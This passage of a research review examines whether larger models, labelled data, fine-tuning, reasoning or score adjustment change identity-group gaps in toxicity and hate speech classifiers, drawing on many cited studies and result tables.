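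These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Two of the 12 models, both from the Llama family, have 70 billion parameters, while the others have 33 billion or fewer. Anything else unusual about those two models could therefore be mistaken for an effect of size. When the researchers included all 19 of their models, only five of the 15 correlations with total parameters remained significant.

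A large gap also does not always show the prejudice that the second view predicts. When models chose who should get an advantage, they tended to choose women, and the two 70-billion-parameter models did so most strongly. The correlation of 0.819 in that row largely reflects this growing preference for women. In the toxic-sentence task, the models overwhelmingly guessed that the author was a man. The choice of the odder sentence is also ambiguous, because a model may call a sentence unusual if it describes something rare.

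### Does reasoning reduce the bias?

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before answering. If these steps corrected the models' first associations, a larger model might learn more prejudice and still make fairer decisions.

Marcuzzi and colleagues found the opposite in forced choices. They had asked the models to reason step by step in all the tests above, and most preferences shrank when they asked for an immediate answer instead. The gender gap of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on RedditBias, for instance, was 0.77 with reasoning and 0.00 without it. Reasoning made little difference in most isolated questions. The researchers suspect that models use the extra steps to justify a preference, and that larger models do so more effectively because they reason better.

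The way the gap is calculated may explain part of the contrast. A model that always picks option A has a parity gap of zero, because it picks each group once when the options are swapped. Models that normally reason at length may default to one option when they have to answer within five tokens, as they did here. A small gap without reasoning may therefore mean that the model's answers didn't depend on the question. The same problem could make small models look fairer than large ones.

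Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, found large reductions in implicit bias in some models. They gave each model a list of words about topics such as careers and families, and had it assign one of two names, such as "Ben" or "Julia", to each word. The score runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means every choice fits the stereotype.

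| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The result is clearest for Claude, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model, whereas for OpenAI they had to compare two different models. They also tested neutral words that usually appear alongside positive or negative words, such as "restore" and "cause", and found that reasoning did not weaken those associations. Reasoning seems to have helped only where post-training had taught a model to avoid stereotypes. That could explain some of the disagreement with Marcuzzi and colleagues, who tested only models with public weights. Apsel and Jones caution that researchers still need to establish how such scores relate to real decisions.

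Bi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Group Fairness Lens for Large Language Models*, report even larger reductions, but in text that models write. They gave models a group and a description taken from social media and asked for a sentence combining them. GPT-4o scored each sentence for toxicity from 0 to 1. In a later version of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 0.39 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Its refusal rate also rose from 2.5% to 18.5%, so some of the improvement may come from declining the task. The researchers also designed a prompt that makes a model write statements about several related groups before answering, which cut average toxicity across four models by about 93%.

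Bi and colleagues found no consistent benefit from size. Vicuna improved from 0.40 with 7 billion parameters to 0.22 with 13 billion, but Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, did worse than the larger Vicuna, at 0.35.

In one test of two Qwen2.5 models, the larger made fewer errors but was more biased towards stereotypes. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, gave models questions about gender for which "cannot be determined" was always the right answer. On sentences from CrowS-Pairs, the seven-billion-parameter model was right 71% of the time, and its wrong answers split almost evenly between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped. The 32-billion-parameter model was right 92% of the time, but its wrong answers leaned clearly towards the stereotype. The difference between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers grew from about 0.4 to 3.4 per 100 questions, so the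 larger model was more biased across all questions, not only among its errors.

The lean towards stereotypes was also stronger in the larger Qwen model on two of the other three tests, with or without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning had mixed effects. It raised the accuracy of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 43% to 76% on one test, but lowered the accuracy of both Qwen models on some of the others. Pearman and colleagues conclude that reasoning is not a reliable remedy. *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that bias can build up during reasoning, but that switching reasoning off made models perform worse. The length of the reasoning did not reliably predict how biased the answer would be.

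### From stereotypes to labels

None of these tests has a model classify text by toxicity or sentiment. A model may associate secretaries with women and still give the same toxicity score to comments about women and men. In Ali and colleagues' experiment, upstream bias mostly grew with model size while the median false positive rate fell. Studies that measure both upstream and downstream bias have found only a weak correlation between them. The test closest to moderation has the model guess who wrote a toxic sentence, but the model is told that the sentence is toxic.

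The strongest correlations with size also come from the forced-choice format, which most classifiers do not use. A moderation system normally scores one comment at a time, which resembles the isolated questions. On the isolated questions, only one of the 15 correlations was significant among the 12 models. Among all 19 models, four were significant, all for race. One of these four was negative, meaning that larger models had smaller racial preferences when guessing who wrote a toxic sentence (r = −0.579). The forced-choice results are more relevant if a moderator asks a model which of two comments is worse.

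A defender of the second view can reply that associations matter most when a text is ambiguous. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that the difference between their two formats nearly disappeared when the text contained the answer. On BBQ, the remaining preference for stereotyped answers never exceeded 0.05. A plain insult or compliment likewise gives a classifier enough information to label it. But "Our Muslim neighbours had another party last night" could be a complaint or a friendly remark, and a model that associates Muslims with conflict may take it as a complaint.

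Some results from actual classifiers fit this reply. In Ghosh and colleagues' tests, words such as "muslim" raised Perspective's scores most in sentences that already had middling scores. In Elbouanani and colleagues' study, politicians' names affected the larger models' output more, though such names are not ordinary identity terms.

Researchers could test the reply directly by grouping comments according to how much human raters disagree about them, then comparing small and large models on each group. If the reply is right, the identity gap should shrink as models get larger on clear comments but persist or grow on disputed ones. HateCheck could not reveal this pattern because it leaves out disputed texts.

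## Third view: labels and fine-tuning data matter more than size

In the HateCheck tests, two BERT models of the same size, fine-tuned on different tweets, performed worst on different groups. According to the third view, this is typical because a classifier's identity gaps depend mostly on its labelled examples and how it is fine-tuned, and only slightly on its number of parameters.

### Fourteen models and two datasets

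The main evidence comes from Baldini and colleagues, who fine-tuned 14 pretrained models with 12 million to 400 million parameters. They used Jigsaw's Civil Comments, with 1.4 million training comments, and HateXplain, with about 15,000 training posts. For each classifier, they calculated the equalized odds difference (EOD) for texts that mention religion, race or gender.

The classifiers had similar accuracy but differed in fairness. On Civil Comments, all of them labelled about 95% of the comments correctly, but their EODs differed by up to 0.10. On HateXplain, the EODs differed by up to 0.15. Large models did not consistently perform better. For religion, ELECTRA-large (335 million parameters) had the best combination of accuracy and EOD on Civil Comments, but DistilBERT (66 million) had the best one on HateXplain.

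Baldini and colleagues then fine-tuned each model 11 times and correlated the EOD with the number of parameters. The correlation was −0.357 for Civil Comments and −0.188 for HateXplain. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation that a straight-line relationship accounts for:

(−0.357)² ≈ 0.13 and (−0.188)² ≈ 0.04

Size therefore accounts for about 13% of the variation in fairness on Civil Comments and 4% on HateXplain.

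A supporter of the first view can object that both correlations are statistically significant (p = 0.000005 and p = 0.017) and negative, meaning that larger models tend to have a lower EOD. The figure of 13% also understates the role of size, because the total variation includes differences between runs of the same model, which no property of the model can explain. If those differences made up half the total, size would account for about a quarter of the variation between the models' averages, a correlation of about −0.5.

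However, the significance is weaker than it looks. The p-values assume that roughly 150 runs are independent, but the runs come from only 14 models, and fine-tuning the same model again does not add another model size. With 14 independent points, a correlation must be at least about 0.53 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level. The results give some support to the first view and none to the second, but they are not firm evidence that size helps.

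Baldini and colleagues also acknowledge that architecture and pretraining text varied along with size. Four of the model families in the study include both a base and a large version, and comparing only those pairs would better isolate the effect of size. The labels are another weakness, since the researchers disagreed with some of them on inspection. They expect the trends to hold elsewhere, but not the exact figures.

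### Chance and the amount of labelled data

A random seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the classifier's last layers. When only the seed changed, DeBERTa-large's EOD for religion on HateXplain ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. That range is wider than the gap between the best and worst of the 14 models in the single-run comparison. DeBERTa-large's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on toxic and on harmless texts, stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. A developer who kept the most accurate run could therefore have ended up with one of the fairest classifiers in the study or one of the least fair.

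The small test set probably explains part of this spread. Only 468 of its posts mention religion, and different decisions on fewer than 90 of them could change the EOD by 0.19. On the much larger Civil Comments, the seed changed the EOD by at most 0.05, which is half the spread between models.

The researchers also fine-tuned the models on increasing fractions of each dataset. On Civil Comments, the EOD generally kept falling after accuracy levelled off. This makes sense if the extra comments include more harmless mentions of identity, which are too rare to affect overall accuracy much. So a developer who stops collecting labels when accuracy stops rising may stop too early. On HateXplain, accuracy had not levelled off even with all the data, and the EOD moved up and down without a clear trend.

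### Does the pretrained model's bias reach the classifier?

Even if larger pretrained models hold stronger stereotypes, this affects moderation only if the stereotypes survive fine-tuning. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested this with word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word by a fixed list of numbers. Words that people use in similar ways get similar lists. A standard measure of upstream gender bias compares how close male and female words are to words about, for example, careers and families:

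s(w) = average similarity of w to career words − average similarity of w to family words

bias = Σ over male words of s(w) − Σ over female words of s(w)

The researchers divided the result by a standard deviation to make scores comparable. They then strengthened or weakened the associations in the embeddings, trained a classifier on each version and checked whether classifier bias changed with embedding bias. They found no overall relationship for hate speech in English. When they edited finished embeddings, embedding bias rose and fell with the gap in true positive rates, but when they altered the text used to train the embeddings, the relationship reversed. In Spanish, gender bias in the embeddings did not correlate positively with classifier bias under any condition.

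The embeddings still affected the classifier. With one common type, precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) was 10 points higher for hate against men than for hate against women, and with another it was 4 points lower. The upstream score did not predict such differences.

A poor choice of measure could explain the weak correlation between bias in word embeddings and bias in the tasks that use them. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis using the same words to measure both. It found moderate to high correlations in a task about which person a pronoun refers to, but still little or none in hate speech detection.

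Steed and colleagues studied a more modern model, RoBERTa base, and tried to change its upstream bias before fine-tuning it on Wikipedia comments. When they added random noise to its word representations, the classifier was nearly as accurate as the original (93% against 94%) and its median bias fell modestly, but the largest gaps, such as the one for "gay", did not shrink. For a separate task, predicting people's occupations from their biographies, they removed gender associations directly. The classifier still recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the biography used "he" as when it used "she".

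Without any intervention, upstream and downstream bias had a correlation of 0.59 across identity terms. Steed and colleagues attribute most of this to web text and Wikipedia comments containing many of the same prejudices. Their regression included both the negative sentiment that RoBERTa associated with each term and the share of the term's mentions that were toxic. An increase of 0.1 in negative sentiment went with a 3.7% higher false positive rate, and an increase of 10 percentage points in the toxic share went with a 6.3% higher rate. In these comments, the toxic share differs between some terms by far more than 10 points.

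Pretraining mattered more when the fine-tuning data contained no information about a term. Steed and colleagues deleted every comment with an identity term and fine-tuned the model again. The classifier's bias across terms still correlated at 0.93 with the original pattern, and it labelled the single word "gay" as toxic. For a network without pretraining, the correlation was only 0.09. The same terms remained the worst affected in the pretrained model, although its overall error rates may have fallen. The influence of pretraining could also explain the three persistent outliers in Ali and colleagues' experiment.

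The experiment does not rule out the second view. Steed and colleagues tested only one size of RoBERTa, and a larger model might bring stronger associations to terms that are rare in the labelled data. Upstream changes can also carry over if developers make them differently. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) describes an extra round of fine-tuning to reduce bias, and the benefits persisted in later hate speech and toxicity classifiers.

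Prompted classifiers are not fine-tuned on task labels, so fine-tuning cannot override what the model has already learned. Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, measured gender bias in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, first in the words to which the models assigned the highest probability and then in their answers to multiple-choice questions. Across 40 occupations, the two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher. But the researchers used the same sentences and the same bias measure for both, which makes a high correlation more likely. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a strong correlation of this kind using a different dataset for the upstream measurement, and the correlation disappeared.

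A high correlation also does not mean that the bias stays the same size. When Sivakumar and colleagues switched to questions, none of which concerned toxicity, the average gap between male and female pronouns fell from 22% to 10% in Llama 3 70B. Llama 3 8B still had a gap of 28%.

### How labels bring in bias

Classifiers can learn shortcuts from an uneven mix of comments, and the labels can also add bias because people disagree about what is toxic.

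In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. The more strongly raters endorsed racist beliefs, the less offensive they found posts that were prejudiced against black people (correlation −0.51). The raters' own race mattered less, with black raters giving these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white raters 3.59. In a second study of 571 posts, each rated by six people, the link with racist beliefs was weaker but still significant. Attitudes also affected ratings of posts in African American English.

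Perspective's scores for the anti-black posts correlated more with the ratings of people with stronger racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of other raters (0.17). This would be consistent with the classifier having learned the prejudices of the people who labeled its training data, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

*Who and What?* (2026) suggests that a rater's opinion of the particular post matters more than demographics. Only two rater characteristics predicted toxicity labels in all three parts of the data: whether the rater was fine with seeing the post and whether the rater wanted it removed. Both are very close to a judgement of toxicity, so the result is hardly surprising and does not show that background is irrelevant.

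Members of a group and outsiders sometimes judge posts about that group differently. In *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025), three members of the group mentioned in a post and three outsiders rated each post. The two panels disagreed on 27.5% of the posts, more often because outsiders called a post toxic when members did not. A classifier trained on outsiders' labels could therefore learn to flag too many posts. For posts about Asian people, however, outsiders more often missed harm that members saw. Raters agreed only moderately overall, so any two panels of three would have disagreed on some posts, but chance would not explain why the disagreement leaned in one direction.

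Raters also usually see a comment without the conversation around it. When Suvarna and colleagues added an invented comment before and after each post, the labels often changed. They tended to change to toxic for posts about Muslims, women and black people, and to harmless for posts about the other groups. A classifier given only the post cannot recover the missing context, however large it is.

The researchers then fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the group members' labels. It was 5.5% more accurate than OpenAI's o4-mini, a general model that had not been trained on those labels. This supports the third view only in part, because the fine-tuned model had learned from the same kind of labels that the test used, and OpenAI has not published o4-mini's size.

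Asking group members for labels does not settle every dispute. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, stresses that people within a community also disagree about them. Language models are not a safe substitute for group members either. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, told two models to label texts from the viewpoint of a member of the targeted group or an outsider. The simulated members detected more hate than the simulated outsiders but, for five of six groups, also flagged more harmless texts. In *ModelCitizens*, human outsiders flagged more than group members did, although both studies took their texts from ToxiGen.

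For most datasets, researchers cannot check whose judgement a classifier has learned. According to *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, more than half do not report their raters' demographics. Many also reduce several ratings to a single label by majority vote, which hides disagreement among raters.

Better labels do not always reduce the gap, though. Nanda, Gowal and Uesato (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Learning from Biased Toxicity Labels*, replaced 95% of the human labels in a set of Civil Comments with more biased labels from other classifiers. They then compared several ways of using the remaining 46,000 human labels. A final round of training on the human labels raised the AUC from about 0.943 to 0.949 but hardly affected fairness. With every method, harmless comments about a group were scored as more toxic than other harmless comments about 68% of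 the time, compared with 50% for a fair classifier. Even a classifier trained only on the human labels was barely better. The human labels and the mix of comments probably contained most of the bias already, so removing the added bias made little difference.

### Changing the data or the scores

If size matters little, developers cannot rely on larger models to close the gaps, but they can add harmless examples, as Dixon and colleagues did. Removing examples seems less effective in pretrained models. Steed and colleagues deleted identity terms and also balanced the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies in each occupation, and the pattern of bias barely changed. Adding harmless comments about gay people gives a classifier evidence that the word "gay" can be harmless, which deleting comments does not provide.

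Developers can also adjust a classifier's output without changing the classifier. Baldini and colleagues tried two methods. One, by Hardt, Price and Srebro, changes some decisions at random, with probabilities chosen to equalise error rates across groups, so two identical comments can receive different decisions. The other, the Fair Score Transformer, adjusts the scores so that average scores for comments with the same true label differ between groups by no more than a chosen limit. The developer picks this limit and the decision threshold together to get an acceptable balance of fairness and accuracy.

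For religion on Civil Comments, adjusting the scores reduced the EOD by about 50% and accuracy by 2%. The calculation takes a few minutes on an ordinary laptop. The table shows the EOD of a BERT classifier for broad categories and some of the groups within them.

| Comments that mention | EOD before | EOD after |
|---|---|---|
| Any religion | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Christians | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Jews | 0.06 | 0.06 |
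| Muslims | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Any race | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Gender or sexual orientation | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| LGBT people | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The researchers fitted the adjustment to the broad categories. It halved the gap for the category that includes LGBT people, but LGBT people did not benefit. A site would also need to know which comments mention an identity to apply the adjustment.

### Robust training and its side effects

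Robust training changes what a classifier learns so that it does not gain average accuracy by doing worse on small groups. In *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024) tried to remove from a BERT classifier's internal representation which group a comment mentions, but not the fact that it mentions one. They trained a second classifier to identify the group from that representation, and adjusted BERT to make this harder. The toxicity classifier kept its F1 score of 0.64 and handled groups missing from its training data better. Masking the words most closely tied to each group lowered the F1 score to 0.55, partly because this also masked words such as "world" and "europe". Neither F1 score shows whether the identity gaps shrank.

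Surana found that robust training can fix one fault and create another. He fine-tuned DistilBERT on 160,000 Civil Comments in three ways. Ordinary training counts every comment equally. Reweighting gives a comment from group g the weight

w = N / (G × n(g))

where N is the number of comments, G the number of groups and n(g) the number of comments in the group, so rare groups count for more. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) instead updates each group's weight q(g) during training:

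q(g) ← q(g) × exp(η × L(g))

Here L(g) is the classifier's current loss on group g, a measure of its error, and η sets how fast the weights change. The groups with the highest loss gain weight fastest.

The table covers comments that mention white people, the group with the largest error gap under ordinary training. Calibration error is the average difference between the classifier's scores and the actual share of toxic comments.

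| Measure | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSN AUC | 0.780 | 0.884 | 0.866 |
| BNSP AUC | 0.948 | 0.830 | 0.855 |
| Error gap at a threshold of 0.5 | 19.9 points | 21.7 points | 20.5 points |
| Extra calibration error compared with comments naming no group | 0.077 | 0.232 | 0.017 |
| Calibration error for comments naming no group | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.118 |
| Harmless comments scored above 0.99 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 3.3% |

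Judging by the two AUCs, both robust methods made classifiers less likely to wrongly flag comments about white people but more likely to miss attacks on them. At a threshold of 0.5, the error gap did not shrink.

The robust methods also made some errors more extreme. "His skin is white like the Clintons" scored 0.91 for toxicity after ordinary training and 0.99 after either robust method. A site that automatically removed only comments scoring above 0.99 would have removed no harmless comments about white people after ordinary training, but about one in 30 after robust training.

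Group DRO nearly equalised the calibration error, but mostly by making the scores less reliable for everyone. This matters to sites that send uncertain cases to human moderators. With ordinary training, sending moderators the least certain 30% of comments reduced the error rate on the rest from 5.35% to 0.75%. With Group DRO, the error rate on the remaining comments rose, because the classifier's confidence no longer indicated which comments it was likely to get right. Even with ordinary training, the gap for comments about white people was 11.4 points after the uncertain comments were removed.

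Surana also gave each group its own threshold. This reduced the gap for white people by only 0.2 points and increased the gap for Muslims by 1.9. Baldini and colleagues had more success, perhaps because they transformed the scores and worked with broad categories that contain thousands of comments. Surana's test set has only 276 comments about white people and 247 about Muslims. He used a single small model, so it is unknown whether a larger one would show the same side effects.

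## Do today's large language models still treat groups differently as classifiers?

Unevenly labelled comments cannot directly cause identity gaps in a prompted classifier. Large language models prompted as classifiers are now very accurate on some standard tests, but recent studies still find gaps between groups. The clearest gap is in the attacks that models miss.

### An early test with 280 billion parameters

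Gopher, which DeepMind announced in December 2021, had 280 billion parameters and no post-training. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) describes how DeepMind's researchers used it as a toxicity classifier. They gave it 20 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic, and followed each with a question asking whether the text contained "rude, hateful, aggressive, disrespectful or unreasonable language" and the answer "yes" or "no". They then added a new comment with the same question and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.

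The AUC was about 0.76 on 10,000 comments. The developers also calculated the three AUC measures that Borkan and colleagues had proposed for individual groups. They counted a comment as being about a group if its identity score for that group was above zero, a generous rule.

The errors differed between groups. Texts about Muslims had a low BPSN AUC, a sign of false positives, while texts about atheists had a low BNSP AUC, a sign of false negatives. *Scaling Language Models* interprets both results this way in its main text, but its chart caption reverses the interpretation and links a high BPSN AUC to over-flagging. The caption is wrong by the definitions of Borkan and colleagues. The result for atheists is probably less certain than the one for Muslims, because a random sample of 10,000 comments likely contains few toxic ones about atheists.

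Gopher therefore had gaps in both directions without any post-training. Its developers calculated the group results only for the largest model, so these results don't show whether the gaps change with size. They also compared six sizes, from 44 million parameters upwards, on an upstream test of how strongly the models linked occupations to men or women. The bias fell slightly as size increased when sentences began "The [occupation] was a", but this trend disappeared when they changed "was" to "is".

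### The same sentences about seven groups

The most tightly controlled recent test is in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026), which uses the 421 HateCheck templates that exist in identical form for all seven of HateCheck's groups. These templates, 325 hateful and 96 harmless, produce 2,947 sentences, one per template for each group. In September 2026, Wang and Song gave these sentences and the rest of HateCheck to four language models from Chinese developers. The prompt asked for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason, but did not define hate speech.

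To find out whether the errors fell evenly, Wang and Song calculated an excess error for each group g:

Δ(g) = average over templates t of [ e(t, g) − average of e(t, h) over the other six groups h ]

Here e is 1 if the model labels the sentence wrongly and 0 if it labels it correctly. A template that the model gets wrong for every group adds nothing, because the two terms cancel, but one that it gets wrong only for women adds 1 to the total for women. Only the group's name changes between versions of a sentence, so a positive result means the name caused the extra errors.

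The table gives the excess errors on hateful sentences in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, all of HateCheck | Hateful templates where the label depended on the group | Excess misses, women | Excess misses, immigrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 10.5% | 8.3 (5.4 to 11.2) | 2.9 (1.0 to 5.1) |
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 6.2% | 4.4 (2.3 to 6.6) | 0.8 (−0.6 to 2.3) |
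| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 2.2% | 1.6 (0.4 to 3.1) | −0.2 (−1.0 to 0.7) |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.9% | 0.6 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.2 (−0.4 to 0.0) |

Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 hateful sentences about women, or about 10%. Given the excess of 8.3 points, its average miss rate for the other six groups must have been about 1.5%. The only clear excess for a group other than women was Hy4's smaller one for immigrants.

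Overall accuracy doesn't predict these gaps. DeepSeek's model had the highest balanced accuracy and the second-largest gap for women, while MiniMax's had the lowest accuracy and the smallest gap. Hy4's misses also don't look random, because when it got a plain sentence wrong, it tended to get the same sentence wrong with altered spelling (correlation 0.55).

Wang and Song note that a fine-tuned BERT model showed the same weakness in the original HateCheck tests, and they call it structural. That seems too strong, because the other BERT model in those tests did worst on disabled people, and MiniMax's model has almost no gap for women, so a language model can evidently avoid the problem. Wang and Song do not give the models' sizes, so the effect of size remains unclear. Three of the four have "Flash" in their names, which developers usually use for faster and cheaper versions, and stronger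 models might behave differently.

### What the models gave as their reasons

Hy4 labelled "I really can't stand women like you" as not hateful but labelled the same sentence about trans people as hateful. In its explanations, the first sentence expressed dislike of a specific individual, while the second expressed aversion to trans people as a group.

Wang and Song looked for this contrast in all the reasons the models gave. When Hy4 missed hate against women, 73% of its reasons denied that the sentence targeted a group or treated it as personal. When it correctly labelled the same templates about other groups, only 4% did. The figures were 56% and 7% for DeepSeek's model, and 67% and 6% for GLM, though GLM's are based on only six templates.

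The labels are better evidence of unequal treatment than the models' explanations. A model's stated reason may not be what determined its answer, so Wang and Song treat the reasons as output to audit, not as a record of the model's workings. Their comparison also sets reasons for "not hateful" labels against reasons for "hateful" labels, and a reason for a "not hateful" label will rarely describe the sentence as an attack on a protected group. When Hy4 missed hate against immigrants, 60% of its reasons were also denials or personal readings. The search patterns count "toward a woman" as a sign of a personal reading but have no equivalent for "toward a Muslim".

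Even so, the personal reading is odd, because these models usually label personal abuse as hate speech. All four made the same mistake on 26 HateCheck sentences, where about three would be expected by chance. In 24 of the 26, the models labelled an insult as hate speech and HateCheck did not, because the target was an individual or a group without protected status, as in "You are human garbage". All four therefore applied a broader definition than HateCheck's to insults that mention no protected group, although two of them applied a narrower one to some attacks on women.

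### Adding a definition

Wang and Song repeated the test with a prompt that included HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex and gender identity among the protected characteristics. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, and GLM's from 1.6 to 1.5.

The gaps remained, and neither of the two larger changes was statistically significant. But the test was too small to rule out a modest benefit. For DeepSeek's model, the confidence interval runs from a 4.1-point reduction to a 0.5-point increase.

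With the definition, Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status, and the model missed 13 sentences that it had caught before, on the grounds that immigrants were not listed. A site that moderates with a written policy, as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard allows, could create such a gap by leaving a group off its list. Listing a group, as the definition does for women, did not reliably close the gap.

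Sending uncertain cases to human moderators would not help much either, because the models were about as confident in their errors about women as in their errors about other groups. MiniMax's model gave a confidence of 0.9 or more in 84% of all its errors.

### Harmless sentences, matched and unmatched

Large language models have produced far fewer false positives on HateCheck than the classifiers of 2020. A balanced accuracy of 0.953 means that the false positive and false negative rates add up to 9.4%, so neither can be higher. MiniMax's model wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences (16%) that quote hate to condemn it, while the early classifiers flagged at least two thirds. Some of the improvement may come from HateCheck being in the models' pretraining text, since it has been public for years.

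On the 96 HateCheck templates that match exactly across groups, the excess false positives for most groups and models were close to zero. GLM still had an excess of 3.6 points (0.2 to 7.8) for black people, equivalent to three or four sentences. Its gap was larger on the full set of harmless sentences, where it wrongly flagged 10.4% of those about black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but that set does not contain the same sentences for every group.

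Eight of GLM's 13 false positives about black people contained reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups, so Wang and Song attribute most of the apparent gap to the make-up of the test. Their matched comparison suggests that the word "black" is no longer enough to get a sentence flagged. But the unmatched figure still matters to a site's users, because errors on reclaimed slurs remove posts only from the groups that use them.

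### Larger and smaller models from the same families

*Navigating the digital spectrum* offers the best recent comparison of model sizes. It tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 and four of Alibaba's Qwen3 on hate speech against ten groups. Each model received a text and the name of a group, and had to decide whether the text was hate speech against that group. The researchers used 666 hateful and 666 harmless texts for every group. They pooled the results from 30 versions of the prompt for each group, which reduces the influence of any one wording.

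The published results include the AUC for each group, along with precision and recall (another name for the true positive rate). With equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, the false positive rate follows from the last two:

FPR = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

The last three columns of the table use this formula and are accurate to within a point or two. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

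| Model | Average AUC over ten groups | Gap between best and worst group | Harmless texts flagged: LGBTQ+ people | Harmless texts flagged: black people | Harmless texts flagged: Christians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.52 | 0.08 | 57% | 58% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.59 | 0.10 | 59% | 55% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.66 | 0.16 | 57% | 54% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.69 | 0.15 | 67% | 63% | 25% |
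| Qwen3 4B | 0.60 | 0.14 | 27% | 22% | 12% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.60 | 0.11 | 73% | 59% | 43% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.67 | 0.15 | 30% | 33% | 14% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.68 | 0.18 | 62% | 64% | 27% |

Larger models were better at the task on average, but none did it well. In the Qwen3 family, almost all the improvement came between 8 and 14 billion parameters, and more than doubling the size again raised the AUC by only about 0.01. The best single result was an AUC of 0.77, from Qwen3 32B on texts about LGBTQ+ people. These texts are evidently much harder to classify than HateCheck's short templates.

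In each model family, the gap in AUC between the best and worst group was wider in the largest model than in the smallest. Averaged over all eight models, the gap was 0.12, with an AUC of 0.69 for LGBTQ+ people and 0.57 for women. Every group's AUC was higher in the largest model of each family than in the smallest, but some groups gained more than others. Between Qwen3 4B and 32B, the AUC rose by 0.11 for Jewish and Latino people but by only 0.04 for women.

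Part of the widening is also unavoidable, because Gemma 3 1B did little better than guessing for any group, which left little room for a gap. Each figure rests on 1,332 texts, so a difference of 0.02 or 0.03 between two gaps could be chance. The comparison gives little support to the first view, that better models have smaller gaps, but it is not strong evidence that size itself widens them.

The models had their highest AUC on texts about LGBTQ+ people. At a threshold of 0.5, though, Gemma 3 27B flagged about two thirds of the harmless texts about them, compared with a quarter of those about Christians. It also missed only 4% of the hate against LGBTQ+ people but 40% of the hate against Christians. Both differences are what one would expect if the model shifts scores up for texts about LGBTQ+ people and down for texts about Christians, and an AUC calculated within each group cannot detect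 such a shift. All but the two smallest Gemma models flagged harmless texts about Christians less often than those about any other group.

In the Gemma family, the difference between LGBTQ+ people and Christians grew with size, from −12 points at one billion parameters to 42 points at 27 billion. In the Qwen3 family, it was larger in the two models that flagged many texts overall (30 points for 8B and 35 for 32B) than in the two that flagged few (15 for 4B and 16 for 14B).

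These gaps are far larger than the ones Wang and Song found in harmless sentences, and there are two plausible explanations. The texts here differ between groups, so the harmless ones about LGBTQ+ people may contain more anger or more slurs than those about Christians. Alternatively, HateCheck's templates may be so simple that modern models can classify them without a shortcut, but may still use one on longer or more ambiguous texts. Swapping the group's name in the natural texts would help to decide between these explanations.

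Post-training could also explain the upward shift for some groups. Developers train models to be careful with hostile remarks about minorities, and this caution could carry over to harmless texts. All eight models were post-trained, and the details may differ between sizes. Google also publishes the Gemma 3 models without post-training, so a researcher could run the same texts through both versions of each size. If the shift appeared only after post-training, size would not be the main cause.

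The instructions had less influence than one might expect. Telling the models to adopt a political role changed the average probability of a "hate" label by at most about 0.13. Changing the wording of the task shifted it by 0.06 to 0.10 in seven of the models and by 0.22 in Gemma 3 1B. Still, a tester who used only one prompt could easily mistake an effect of its wording for a difference between models.

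### Seven systems and 125 groups

Two systems can have gaps of similar size but for different groups, so a person's protection can depend on which system a site uses. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems were two dedicated moderation models from OpenAI and Mistral, four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3), and Perspective. Every group appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences.

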